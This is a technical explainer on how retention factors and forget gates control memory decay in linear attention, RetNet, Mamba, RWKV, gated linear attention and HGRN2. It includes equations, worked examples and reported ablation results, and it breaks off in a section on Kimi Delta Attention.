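# Forget gates and learned decay in Mamba, RWKV and gated linear attention

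## Why a fixed-size state has to lose information

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most large language models are Transformers. A Transformer stores two vectors per layer for every token it has read and uses all of them at each new token, so the memory it needs grows with the text. Mamba, RWKV and gated linear attention avoid this growth. Their layers store information from the text in a fixed-size array of numbers called the recurrent state, which is no larger for a book than for a sentence.

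These models also multiply the state by numbers between 0 and 1 at every token, which makes older content fade. In most current versions, a part of the layer called the forget gate computes these numbers from the text as the model reads it. Designers add this forgetting, even though the model's memory is already limited, because of how the state stores information.

### Writing to the state and reading from it

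For each token, a layer computes three vectors by multiplying the token's representation with learned matrices. The key k is a label to store something under, the value v is the thing to store, and the query q is the label to look something up under. The layer writes by adding one term to the state S:

S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^T

The term k_t v_t^T is a grid of numbers, with one row for each number in the key and one column for each number in the value; every cell holds the product of the two. To read, the layer multiplies the state by the query, o_t = S_t^T q_t. Since the state is the sum of all the writes so far, the answer is a sum too:

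o_t = (k_1 · q_t) v_1 + (k_2 · q_t) v_2 + … + (k_t · q_t) v_t

Every value ever written comes back, weighted by the dot product of its key with the query.

*Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) introduced this scheme as linear attention. A Transformer weights each past value by the exponential of a dot product, so it must go through the past again for every query. Linear attention replaces the exponential with a plain dot product of transformed vectors. The sum over the past then no longer depends on the query, so the layer can carry it forward from token to token. This made generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences. The paper's version also divides each answer by a running total of the keys, a step that many later models omit.

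Suppose a layer with two-dimensional keys stores the value (4, 1) under the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 3) under the key (0, 1). The state is then a matrix with rows (4, 1) and (2, 3). The two keys are orthogonal (their dot product is zero), so a query equal to either key returns exactly the value stored there. Now a third token writes the value (5, 10) under the key (0.6, 0.8). No nonzero two-dimensional key can be orthogonal to both earlier keys, and this one has a dot product of 0.6 with the first and 0.8 with the second. The state becomes a matrix with rows (7, 7) and (6, 11).

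| Key used as query | Value stored | Answer after two writes | Answer after three writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (7, 7) |
| (0, 1) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (6, 11) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (5, 10) | not yet written | (9, 13) |

All three answers are now wrong because of interference, including the one for the pair the layer has just written. The state still contains every write at full strength, but the writes are added together and the query cannot separate them.

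A larger state can hold more associations before retrieval errors become unavoidable. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) noted in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal keys, so storing more than d associations must produce retrieval errors. With 256-dimensional keys, a 2,048-token text makes eight writes per orthogonal direction. The errors can be small if the keys overlap only slightly, and training can push the keys apart. But a larger state does not remove every error. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) splits the retrieval error of one such memory into a part that shrinks as the memory grows and a part set by the geometry of the stored items.

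Any recurrent model, however it updates its state, also has a minimum state size for perfect recall. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) derives this minimum from a communication game. Alice feeds the model N/2 items, each with a one-bit label, and gives Bob the final state. If the model can recall every label, Bob can recover Alice's list of labels and check whether it and his own list both have a 1 in the same place. This check is known to take N/2 bits of communication. A state of m numbers with p bits each carries only mp bits, so m must be at least N/(2p).

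This bound is generous for real models. A single grid of 256 by 512 numbers at 16 bits reaches it only at about four million tokens. Labels in real text carry more than one bit. According to *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026), which accounts for this, the state memory needed for reliable recall grows in proportion to the number of facts and with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Even so, recall in trained models gets worse at loads far below these limits, which suggests that the usual problem is interference more than raw storage.

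### The retention factor

A layer with an overfull state can at least favour some of its contents over others. The simplest way is to shrink the old state before each write:

S_t = α_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^T

Here α_t is the retention factor, a number between 0 and 1. The layer keeps all of the old state when α_t is 1 and erases it when α_t is 0.

In the example above, a retention factor of 0.5 at the third token changes the answer for the third key from (9, 13) to (7, 11.5). The correct value is (5, 10), so the error has halved. But the decay also weakens the older pairs. A query with the first key now returns (5, 6.5), of which only (2, 0.5) comes from the value stored under that key. The other (3, 6) is interference from the third write, which is as large as before. With a retention factor of 0, the third answer would be exactly right and the first two values would be gone. Forgetting makes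 recent writes easier to read and older ones harder to read, without adding room to the state. This helps whenever the next token depends mostly on recent text.

It is also a blunt instrument, since it shrinks wanted and unwanted content alike. (The delta rule, an update that removes only what the state holds under the current key, is more selective.)

Writing out the recurrence for three tokens shows how the factors combine:

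S_3 = α_3 α_2 k_1 v_1^T + α_3 k_2 v_2^T + k_3 v_3^T

The write made at token s survives at token t with weight α_{s+1} × α_{s+2} × … × α_t, called the cumulative retention. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, write it as the ratio γ_t/γ_s, where γ_t is the product of all retention factors up to t. A token's factor scales only the writes made before it. Because no factor exceeds 1, a write's weight can never increase after it has shrunk. A single factor of 0.1 reduces earlier writes to 10% of their previous weight, which is a greater loss than a hundred factors of 0.99 cause, since those together leave 37%.

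When the retention factor α is constant, we can summarize its effect by the half-life, the number of tokens n after which half of a write remains. Setting α^n = 0.5 gives n = ln 0.5 / ln α.

| Retention factor | Half-life in tokens | Share of a write left after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 3 | practically none |
| 0.99 | about 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | about 693 | 37% |
| 0.9999 | about 6,900 | 90% |

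When the decay factor α is close to 1, a small increase can greatly lengthen the half-life. Raising α from 0.99 to 0.9999 lengthens it a hundredfold. A constant factor below 1 also limits the magnitude of the state. If all writes are equally large, their weights add up to at most 1/(1 − α), so a layer at 0.99 never holds more than the equivalent of 100 full writes, while a layer at 1 keeps accumulating for as long as the text lasts.

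A layer usually contains several memories of this kind, called heads, and each coordinate within a head is a channel. Some models compute one retention factor for the whole head (scalar decay). Others compute one for each channel (vector decay), so parts of the same memory can fade at different speeds.

Many papers call α the "decay value" or "decay", which is easy to misread because a high value means little forgetting. For example, *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention* (Qin, Shen and Zhong, 2025) describes a model with decay values near 1 as "akin to linear attention without decay". In some of the older literature on recurrent networks, α instead stands for the share of the state that the network replaces, and 1 − α for the share that it keeps.

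### From the LSTM to RetNet

Recurrent networks had the problem of an overfull state long before large language models existed. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, carried the content of each memory cell forward with a fixed weight of 1 and added new input to it. In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) found that on a continuous stream of input, with no marked ends at which to reset the network, the state may grow until the network breaks down. They replaced the fixed 1 with a computed number, the forget gate. The standard LSTM failed on continual versions of their benchmark problems, and the LSTM with forget gates solved them easily. According to the tutorial *Understanding LSTM* (2019), the gate's bias starts at a positive value so that an untrained network keeps nearly everything. In 2015, Greff et al. and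 Jozefowicz et al. found the forget gate to be the crucial part of the LSTM. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018) removed the other two gates. Their network classified handwritten digits, read in pixel by pixel, with 99% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for the full LSTM. This result depended heavily on the starting values. A common choice of bias gives an initial retention factor of 0.73, which leaves about 4% of a memory after ten steps, so they started the longest-lived cells at 0.9987, which leaves 97% after twenty.

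In 2020, linear attention brought back the fixed weight of 1 and the problem that came with it. *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model without a decay term has difficulty forgetting, which some researchers suspect contributes to its instability on long texts. *Retentive Network* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simplest remedy in its model, RetNet, which multiplies the state of each head by a constant γ that neither training nor the text can change. In the main experiments, 1 − γ ranged from 1/32 in the fastest-decaying head to 1/512 in the slowest, which corresponds to half-lives of about 22 and 355 tokens. In tests with 200-million-parameter versions, removing the decay (γ = 1) raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 26.05 to 27.86, and giving all heads the same γ of 127/128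 raised it to 27.02. Decay therefore helps, and several decay rates help more than one. The effect is moderate, however, since removing an unrelated gate on the layer's output did about as much harm. An ordinary linear Transformer in the same comparison scored 40.24, so most of RetNet's lead over it must come from something other than decay. A constant γ also makes a character's name fade at the same rate as a comma, a limitation addressed by gates computed from the input.

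### Two tests of retrieval

Perplexity is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are predictable from the text just before them, so it can miss what a state has lost. Researchers therefore test whether the model can recall a particular item from earlier in the text.

In passkey retrieval, a model must repeat a short number hidden in a long text. *Landmark Attention* (Mohtashami and Jaggi, 2023) built such texts by repeating a few stock sentences about green grass and blue sky and inserting a random number between 1 and 50,000 at a random position. The prompt ends by asking for the pass key, and the answer counts as correct if the first integer the model generates is the right one. LLaMA 7B, a Transformer of the time, succeeded on texts up to slightly longer than the 2,048-token sequences it was trained on, then failed completely. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key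 to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) reports that almost all language models can find the passkey within the range they can handle, probably because its sentence looks so different from the filler. For a recurrent model, the difficulty is mainly distance. After 10,000 tokens of filler, a constant retention factor of 0.9999 per token leaves 37% of the original write, and a factor of 0.999 leaves less than 0.01%.

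Associative recall depends more on the number of items the model has to store. The model reads a key followed by a value, and must produce the value when the key appears again. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a text that explains "Hakuna Matata" as "no worries", so that a reader can complete the explanation the second time. They searched ordinary text for such tokens by finding word pairs that had already occurred in the same passage but were rare in the training data. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average perplexity gap between Transformers and the attention-free models of the day. An early RWKV with 169 million parameters had a perplexity of 5.70 on these tokens, compared with 2.16 for a Transformer with 125 million, though RWKV was slightly better on all other tokens.

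Earlier synthetic versions of the task did not reveal this weakness because they had only one question per text and used a tiny vocabulary. Arora and colleagues therefore proposed multi-query associative recall, which has many questions at varying distances from their answers and a large vocabulary. It has become a standard test for recurrent models. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) found that a larger state improves recall within each type of architecture, but that different architectures with states of the same size do not perform equally well.

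Gating seems to be part of the difference. In an experiment in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), the accuracy of gated linear attention rose steadily with the size of the state, and more pairs needed a larger state. Linear attention without a gate was accurate only with the smallest number of pairs. At 16 and 24 pairs its accuracy stayed low at every state size tried, while a Transformer with full attention answered at least 99.9% of the queries correctly throughout. Adding full-attention layers to a recurrent model is therefore a common remedy. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with different mixtures and found that recall improved markedly as the share of full-attention layers rose, although general language-modelling performance hardly changed.

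## How Mamba's step size sets forgetting and writing together

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) makes the retention factor, which is constant in RetNet, depend on the current token. Its forget gate computes a positive step size Δ for each channel. Δ sets both how much of the old state survives and how strongly the layer writes the new token.

### Where the step size comes from

Mamba is a state space model. Models of this family start from an equation for a state that changes continuously over time:

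h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t)

The input x pushes the state h up or down, while a negative A makes h shrink towards zero. Without any input, a share exp(ΔA) of the state remains after a time Δ. Tokens in text have no inherent duration, so the model has to assign each one a duration Δ. With a larger Δ, the old state decays further and the new input acts for longer, so Δ controls both forgetting and writing.

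Earlier state space models such as S4 used the same learned parameters at every token. This let them process a whole sequence at once as a convolution (a weighted sum of earlier inputs with fixed weights), which is fast on GPUs. Gu and Dao gave up the convolution so that they could compute Δ, B and C from the text, where C is the vector used to read the state. They made up for the lost speed with a program that keeps the state in the GPU's fast on-chip memory. In the terms of linear attention, B corresponds to the key, x to the value and C to the query.

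### One token, step by step

Each channel of a Mamba layer has a small state of its own, typically 16 numbers, which we can call its entries. At each token, the layer does the following:

1. It multiplies the token's representation by learned matrices and adds a learned bias, which gives one number z for each channel.
2. It applies the softplus function, Δ = ln(1 + e^z), which turns any z into a positive number.
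3. It computes a retention factor α = exp(ΔA) for each entry. A is a negative number that training sets separately for each entry and that does not depend on the text.
4. It multiplies the old entry by α and adds Δ × B × x, where x is the channel's input.
5. It multiplies the entries by C and adds them up to produce the channel's output.

With A = −1, z = 2 gives Δ ≈ 2.13 and a retention factor of about 0.12, while z = −4 gives Δ ≈ 0.018 and a retention factor of about 0.98. Code such as *modeling mamba* stores the logarithm of A's magnitude so that A can stay negative however training changes the stored number.

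The half-life formula from the previous section becomes 0.69/(Δ|A|) when α = exp(ΔA). For z well below zero, Δ is close to e^z, so lowering z by 1 makes the half-life about 2.7 times as long. But Δ never reaches zero, so the layer loses a little of its state even when it writes almost nothing from the current token.

Before training shapes the matrices, the bias largely determines Δ. Gu and Dao chose a starting Δ between 0.001 and 0.1 for each channel, a range they took from earlier state space models, and set the bias to the z that produces it (between about −6.9 and −2.3). The 16 entries of a channel start with A = −1, −2, ..., −16. Half-lives within the layer can therefore range from less than one token to about 693 tokens.

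The Mamba paper describes drawing the starting values of Δ uniformly, which would put only 9% of the channels below Δ = 0.01. The open-source reimplementation lrnnx draws them uniformly on a logarithmic scale, which puts half of the channels below 0.01, so the untrained layer has many more slow channels. lrnnx also marks the bias so that general set-up code does not reset it to zero. A zero bias would start every channel at a Δ of about 0.69, and even an entry with A = −1 would have a half-life of one token.

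### The step size as a classical gate

Gu and Dao proved that, in a simple case, this procedure is the same as the gating in older recurrent networks. Take a channel with one entry, and set A = −1 and B = 1. The retention factor is then

exp(−Δ) = exp(−ln(1 + e^z)) = 1/(1 + e^z) = 1 − σ(z)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that the LSTM also uses for its gates. To find the strength of the write, they solved the continuous equation over a step of length Δ, on the assumption that the input stays constant during the step. This method, the zero-order hold, gives a weight of (exp(ΔA) − 1)/A × B. With the same settings, the weight is 1 − exp(−Δ), or σ(z). The whole update becomes

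h_t = (1 − σ(z)) h_{t−1} + σ(z) x_t

The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the input, and a higher z shifts weight from the old state to the input. Mamba's gate therefore works in the opposite direction to an LSTM's forget gate, where a high value keeps the old state. An LSTM also computes its forget and input gates separately, so it can keep the old content and add new content at full strength.

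For other values of A, the retention factor is (1 − σ(z))^|A|. The 16 entries of an untrained channel therefore use the first to sixteenth powers of the same gate value, 1 − σ(z). They forget at different rates, but a change in z speeds up or slows down forgetting in all of them.

### What the released code does differently

The released code for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 multiplies the input by Δ instead of σ(z), although the Mamba paper states the zero-order hold. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) point out this difference in *Mamba-3*. They call the code's method exponential-Euler, because it treats the decay exactly and approximates the effect of the input by Euler's rule, which multiplies the input's current effect by the length of the step. Retention is the same under both methods. The table compares the writes for A = −1 and B = 1.

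| z | Δ | Retention factor | Write by the paper's formula | Write in the released code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.127 | 0.88 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 2.127 | 0.12 | 0.881 | 2.127 |
| 4 | 4.018 | 0.02 | 0.982 | 4.018 |

The two columns nearly match for small steps but differ for large ones. At z = 2, the released code keeps 12% of the old state and adds 213% of the input, so the result is no longer an average. Under the paper's formula, the amount written never exceeds the input, but in the code it keeps growing with z.

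The gap is wider for entries that decay faster. With A = −16, the formula limits the write to a sixteenth of the input, so at z = 2 the code writes about 34 times as much. Training can compensate for some of this by making B smaller. The code's rule lacked a justification until Lahoti and colleagues derived it as an approximation with a single-step error of order Δ².

### Strong writes erase and weak writes preserve

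Suppose a channel with A = −1 has just stored a character's name, and the next ten tokens are fillers with z = −4. Each filler leaves 98% of the state in place, so 83% of the name remains after all ten. Each also writes with less than a hundredth of the strength of a token with z = 2. If the eleventh token has z = 2, it cuts the name to 10% of its original strength while writing itself.

Linking forgetting to writing works well for many texts. A small Δ lets the model ignore a filler such as "um" and preserve its existing state. A large Δ is useful when earlier text is no longer relevant. For example, training pipelines often join unrelated documents into one sequence. Gu and Dao note that a selective model can clear its state at the boundary, whereas a model with constant parameters mixes the documents.

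The link does harm when a text adds important facts without making the earlier ones obsolete, as a list of names and telephone numbers does. Each new pair needs a strong write, and a strong write through Δ reduces all the earlier pairs in the same channel. Lowering Δ throughout would preserve them, but it would also weaken every new write. (Methods that rescale Δ for long texts have to deal with the same link.)

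A Mamba layer can partly separate forgetting from writing. Each channel has its own Δ, so one channel can write the new token while another keeps its old content. In the released code, the strength of the write does not depend on A, so a state entry whose A is close to zero can take a strong write and lose little. With A = −0.01, for example, a Δ of 2.13 still leaves 98% of the old content.

In principle, a large B could also produce a strong write at a small Δ. But B would have to be about 117 times as large at z = −4 as at z = 2 to have the same effect, and all the channels of a Mamba-1 layer share the same B. Setting B near zero at a large Δ clears the past without writing the new token. Changing Δ therefore always changes both forgetting and writing, but the layer can partly separate them by adjusting B.

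### The 2023 tests of selectivity

Gu and Dao used the word selectivity for a model's ability to keep or ignore a token depending on its content. They tested it with selective copying, in which the model reads a sequence of 4,096 tokens, 16 of them data tokens placed at random among noise tokens, and must then reproduce the data tokens. A model with constant parameters can solve the ordinary copying task by keeping track of time alone, because the distance between a token and its copy is always the same. That method fails in selective copying because the spacing is random.

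A small two-layer model with S4, whose parameters are constant, reached 18.3% accuracy. Replacing S4 with the selective layer raised this to 97.0%. Gu and Dao also tested S4 inside the Mamba architecture, which has a gate that multiplies the layer's output by numbers computed from the input but does not act on the recurrent state. This model reached only 56.4%. The full Mamba model, which uses the selective layer in the same architecture, reached 99.8%.

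This is good evidence that a model needs input-dependent parameters to filter out noise. It does not show how much Δ contributes, because the selective layer also computes B and C from the input, and a B near zero could keep noise out of the state too. The model only has to store 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 16, so the task tests filtering much more than capacity. But it does require very small steps. With A = −1, keeping half of a write through 4,000 noise tokens requires a Δ of about 0.00017, or a z of about −8.7.

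In a more direct test on ordinary text, reported in the same paper, Gu and Dao trained language models with about 350 million parameters and varied which of Δ, B and C depended on the input. The table row in which only B and C depend on the input comes from a separate experiment in the paper on the size of the Δ projection.

| Parameters computed from the input | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 10.93 |
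| B only | 10.15 |
| C only | 9.98 |
| Δ only | 9.81 |
| B and C | 9.12 |
| Δ, B and C | 8.71 |

Gu and Dao concluded that Δ is the most important of the three parameters. Making Δ alone depend on the input does help most, but only slightly more than doing the same for C. A model with a constant Δ and input-dependent B and C achieves about four fifths of the total improvement. Adding an input-dependent Δ to that model lowers perplexity by 0.41, compared with 1.12 when nothing else depends on the input, so the benefits of the three parameters evidently overlap. A model with a constant Δ also still forgets, since each entry decays at a fixed rate, much as in RetNet. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of adjusting the decay to the text, which is moderate in models of this size.

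The projection that computes Δ can be very small. Gu and Dao first had it produce a single number per token for all channels, reasoning that if a token should be ignored, every channel should ignore it. Using one number lowered perplexity from 9.12 to 8.97, and widening the projection to 64 numbers produced the rest of the gain. Differences between channels thus seem to matter at least as much as a shared signal to keep or skip a token.

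A larger state helped little unless B and C depended on the input. Increasing it from 1 to 16 entries per channel lowered perplexity from 9.73 to 8.71 with input-dependent B and C, but only from 9.88 to 9.81 with constant ones.

### One retention factor per head in Mamba-2

In Mamba-1, every entry of every channel's state has its own retention factor. Mamba-2, introduced in *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024), groups the channels into heads of 64 or 128 and gives each head a single Δ and a single A, so each head has one retention factor per token.

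Mamba-2 uses far fewer retention factors than Mamba-1. In the Mamba-2 models that Lahoti and colleagues tested, a head has 64 channels of 128 entries, and all 8,192 entries are multiplied by the same factor. At a model width of 2,048, a layer has 64 heads, so it computes 64 retention factors per token. A Mamba-1 layer of the same width, with 16 entries per channel, applies 65,536 factors, although it derives them all from 4,096 step sizes and the fixed values of A.

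Dao and Gu gave up a little expressive power for speed. With one factor per head, most of the computation becomes matrix multiplication, for which GPUs have special hardware. The new algorithm ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba-1's and allowed a state eight times as large with little slowdown. An experiment in the original Mamba paper may help explain why the loss was small. When Gu and Dao gave all the entries the same initial A of −1/2 instead of a range of values, perplexity rose only from 8.71 to 8.85.

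The simplification also makes the coupling coarser, because a strong write in Mamba-2 reduces everything in its head, including what a slowly decaying entry might have preserved in Mamba-1. Only the other heads can then retain older content. Heads start with very different decay rates. The training code *core mamba* draws Δ from the same range as before and the magnitude of A from 1 to 16, which again allows half-lives from less than one token to 693 tokens.

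This coupling is easy to overlook in the Mamba-2 paper because its equations absorb Δ into B. The recurrence then looks like ordinary linear attention with a retention factor, and writing appears independent of forgetting.

### A third term in Mamba-3

Mamba-3 changes the discretisation, the rule that turns the continuous equation into an update for each token. Euler's rule uses only the input at the end of a step. Lahoti and colleagues replaced it with a weighted combination of the inputs at both ends, which adds a third term:

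h_t = α_t h_{t−1} + (1 − λ_t) Δ_t α_t B_{t−1} x_{t−1} + λ_t Δ_t B_t x_t

The layer computes λ, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. At λ = 1 the middle term disappears, leaving the Mamba-2 rule. With A = −1, z = 2 and λ = 0.5, the layer keeps 12% of the old state and adds the previous token's input with weight 0.13 and the current token's input with weight 1.06. The layer therefore writes part of each token's input one step late, with a weight that depends on the next token's Δ and λ.

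The gain in language modelling is small. In models with 440 million parameters, a learned λ gave a perplexity of 15.72, compared with 15.76 for a constant λ of 1/2 and 15.81 for λ = 1. The new rule is provably a more accurate approximation when λ stays close to 1/2, but the models did better without this constraint, so the benefit probably comes more from flexibly mixing neighbouring tokens than from numerical accuracy.

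Δ has a third function in Mamba-3, which rotates pairs of state entries at each token by an angle proportional to Δ. A rotation changes the direction of the stored content without shrinking it, so the retention factor is still exp(ΔA). The rotation helps with tasks in which the state must switch back and forth, such as tracking whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones. Mamba-3 solved this task, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

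Mamba-3 also computes A from the current token, a smaller change but the one that most directly affects the coupling. Two tokens with the same Δ can now have different retention factors. If a token has a large Δ and an A close to zero, the layer writes it strongly and still keeps nearly all of the past. Gu and Dao guessed in 2023 that an input-dependent A would make little difference, and Lahoti and colleagues found that it performed about as well as a fixed one. They adopted the input-dependent A so that all the parameters of the state space model would depend on the input. The coupling thus seems to do little harm to general performance, though an input-dependent A could still help on texts with many facts to remember, where strong writes do the most damage.

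## How RWKV and gated linear attention compute their decay

In Mamba, a single step size sets both the decay and the strength of the write. RWKV, gated linear attention and most of their relatives compute the two separately. Most of them share one update rule:

S_t = diag(α_t) S_{t−1} + k_t v_t^T

The retention factor α_t is now a vector, and diag(α_t) multiplies row i of the state by the i-th entry of α_t. Row i holds what earlier tokens stored through the i-th entry of their keys, so each key channel decays at its own rate. The models differ mainly in the function that produces α_t, which sets the fastest and slowest rates at which a channel can decay.

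### RWKV-4 and RWKV-5: a learned rate for each channel

RWKV is a family of openly released recurrent language models. In RWKV-4, each channel has a learned, non-negative rate w and a retention factor α = e^(−w) (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023, *RWKV*). The rate does not depend on the input text. The factor is 1 when w = 0 and approaches 0 as w grows.

Unlike later versions, which have a matrix as their state, RWKV-4 keeps two running sums per channel, one of weighted values and one of the weights alone, and outputs their ratio. A value with n tokens between it and the current one has the weight exp(k − nw), where k is its key in that channel and w is the channel's decay rate. Both sums shrink by the same factor at each token, so decay alone does not weaken the output. An old value loses influence only as newer values join the average. A larger key can also offset decay. At w = 0.01,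 raising the key by 1 makes up for 100 tokens of decay.

RWKV-5 replaced the ratio with a matrix state like the one above. *Eagle and Finch* (Peng, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) defines RWKV-5's retention factor as α = exp(−exp(ω)), with one trained number ω per channel. The inner exponential is always positive, so α lies strictly between 0 and 1 for any ω.

RWKV-4, 5 and 6 read the old state before they apply the current token's decay, and add the current token's own contribution with a separate learned weight. What a token writes to the state therefore reaches the next token at full strength. In RWKV-6, where the decay depends on the text, a token marking the start of a new document still reads the old document's content, because its low retention factor affects only the tokens after it.

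### RWKV-6: a rate for each token

RWKV-6 keeps the double exponential but computes its input from the text, so α_t = exp(−exp(d_t)). The gate first mixes the representations of the current and previous tokens, in proportions that also depend on both. It then compresses the mixture to 64 numbers, passes them through tanh (which limits each to between −1 and 1), expands them to one number per channel, and adds a learned bias:

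d_t = λ + tanh(x A) B

The bias λ gives each channel a default rate, as in RWKV-5, and the small network shifts it up or down at each token. At a model width of 2,048, the matrices A and B together hold about 262,000 numbers, a sixteenth as many as a single full-size matrix.

A higher d means faster forgetting. The retention factor α is 0.993 at d = −5, 0.37 at d = 0 and 0.0006 at d = 2. The half-life is 0.69 × e^(−d) tokens, so lowering d by 1 makes it 2.7 times as long. In Mamba, this ratio holds only for small steps. The formula allows any α between 0 and 1, but a trained channel has a narrower range because the tanh keeps the shift in d from exceeding the summed magnitudes of that channel's 64 weights in B.

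RWKV-6 writes every token at full strength, no matter how slowly the channel decays. A channel whose decay factor stays at 0.999 can therefore accumulate the equivalent of 1,000 writes.

### RWKV-7: a floor of 0.545

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* that entries in RWKV-6's state grow into the thousands. An intermediate version, RWKV-6c, multiplied each key channel by 1 − α, so that the new state was a weighted average of the old state and the new write. RWKV-7 dropped this constraint to gain flexibility, but its state still stays in a stable range. It also removes individual associations from the state, separately from the decay.

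The decay formula changed as well:

α_t = exp(−e^(−0.5) × σ(d_t))

The sigmoid σ lies between 0 and 1 and e^(−0.5) is about 0.607, so α lies between exp(−0.607) ≈ 0.545 and 1. At the fastest decay, a channel has a half-life of 1.1 tokens. The formula puts almost no limit on slow decay. At d = −7, for example, the half-life is about 1,250 tokens.

Peng and colleagues chose this range to keep the condition number of diag(α_t) small. The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest retention factor at a token, and this range limits it to at most 1.83. RWKV-6 has no such limit, since one channel can keep nearly everything at a token where another loses nearly everything. They found that the smaller range made training more stable and improved accuracy.

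### Gated linear attention: a sigmoid to the power 1/16

The gate in gated linear attention starts from an ordinary sigmoid, as in the LSTM, and raises it to a small power:

α_t = σ(z_t)^(1/16)

In gated linear attention, one small matrix reduces the input to 16 numbers, and a second turns those into a pre-activation z, the sigmoid's input, for each key channel. A higher z means slower forgetting. Yang and colleagues added the exponent on the sigmoid's output to encourage slow forgetting.

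| Pre-activation z | Plain sigmoid | Sigmoid to the power 1/16 | Half-life with the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.535 | 1.1 tokens |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.778 | 2.8 tokens |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.958 | 16 tokens |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.992 | 87 tokens |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.9989 | 611 tokens |

At z = 0, the gate sigmoid(z)^(1/16) is 0.5^(1/16) ≈ 0.958, which gives a half-life of 16 tokens, compared with one token for a plain sigmoid. The exponent makes the half-life 16 times longer for any z.

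The exponent matters most at the start of training. If the gate begins with small random weights and a bias near zero, its pre-activations are all close to 0. After 20 tokens, a plain sigmoid would then leave about a millionth of a write, while the gate with the exponent leaves 42%. The gradient shrinks in the same proportion because it is multiplied by the same retention factors. With a plain sigmoid, a prediction error at token 21 could hardly correct what the layer wrote at token 1, so the gate would struggle to learn to keep that write.

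RWKV-6, like the LSTM, depends on its bias for the same purpose, since its formula gives only 0.37 at a pre-activation of 0.

In gated linear attention, α can come arbitrarily close to 0, but the exponent makes small values hard to reach. A retention factor of 0.1, for example, requires z ≈ −37. At ordinary pre-activations, the model therefore forgets about as slowly as RWKV-7.

The logarithm of the gate σ(z)^(1/16) is −softplus(−z)/16, so the gate has the same form as Mamba's exp(ΔA), with A fixed at −1/16 and the sign of z reversed. Unlike Mamba, gated linear attention does not multiply the write by Δ, so it can store a new fact at full strength while keeping 99.9% of the old state, which is difficult in Mamba.

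### HGRN2: a learned floor and a tied write

HGRN2 (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has the same recurrence as gated linear attention but computes the retention factor and the key differently. It keeps two features of an older model, HGRN, whose state was a vector instead of a matrix.

One is a learned lower bound β for each channel in each layer. An ordinary sigmoid gate g fills the range above it:

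α = β + (1 − β) g

The bound β is 0 in the first layer and rises from layer to layer. HGRN2 computes it by applying a softmax across the layers, which turns one learned number per layer into positive shares that add up to 1. A layer's bound is the sum of the shares up to that layer, minus the first share. With equal shares in a 24-layer model, β would be 0 in the first layer, 0.5 in the thirteenth and 0.958 in the last. A channel in the last layer would then need at least 16 tokens to lose half its content. Qin and colleagues wanted the lower layers to handle nearby text and the upper layers to keep information for longer.

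The bound also makes high retention factors easier to reach. A plain sigmoid needs a pre-activation of 6.9 to output 0.999, where its curve is nearly flat and learning is slow. With β = 0.958, a pre-activation of 3.7 gives the same retention factor.

The other inherited feature ties writing to forgetting. HGRN2 has no separate key and uses 1 − α in its place:

S_t = diag(α_t) S_{t−1} + (1 − α_t) v_t^T

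A token therefore writes only to the channels that it partly clears. If α is 0.1 in one channel and 0.999 in the others, the layer replaces most of the content in that channel and leaves the rest of the head almost unchanged. This is more selective than Mamba-2, where a strong write weakens everything in the head. But a high floor on α also limits the key. In a channel with β = 0.958, the write weight can't exceed 0.042, so a token can write strongly there only if its value vector is large.

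HGRN2 and gated linear attention share a recurrence, so comparing them tests their two parameterisations. With 1.3 billion parameters, HGRN2 had a perplexity of 16.9 on Wikipedia text, compared with 17.6 for gated linear attention. This experiment cannot separate the effect of the floor from that of the tied write, and the difference may also depend on training details. In the same comparison, RetNet, whose decay is constant, scored 17.3, better than gated linear attention. Yang and colleagues had found RetNet clearly worse with models of the same size, at 18.64 against 17.22 for gated linear attention.

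### Kimi Delta Attention and the choice between scalar and vector decay

Moonshot AI developed Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) for its model Kimi Linear. KDA combines a retention factor for each key channel with the delta rule, which corrects the value stored under the current key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that KDA becomes Gated DeltaNet, an older design, if all the channels of a head have the same retention factor.

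The original gate is Mamba's formula again. In the code that AMD's *KDA ⇄ FLA Parity in Primus* describes, the logarithm of α is

log α = −exp(A_log) × softplus(g + b)

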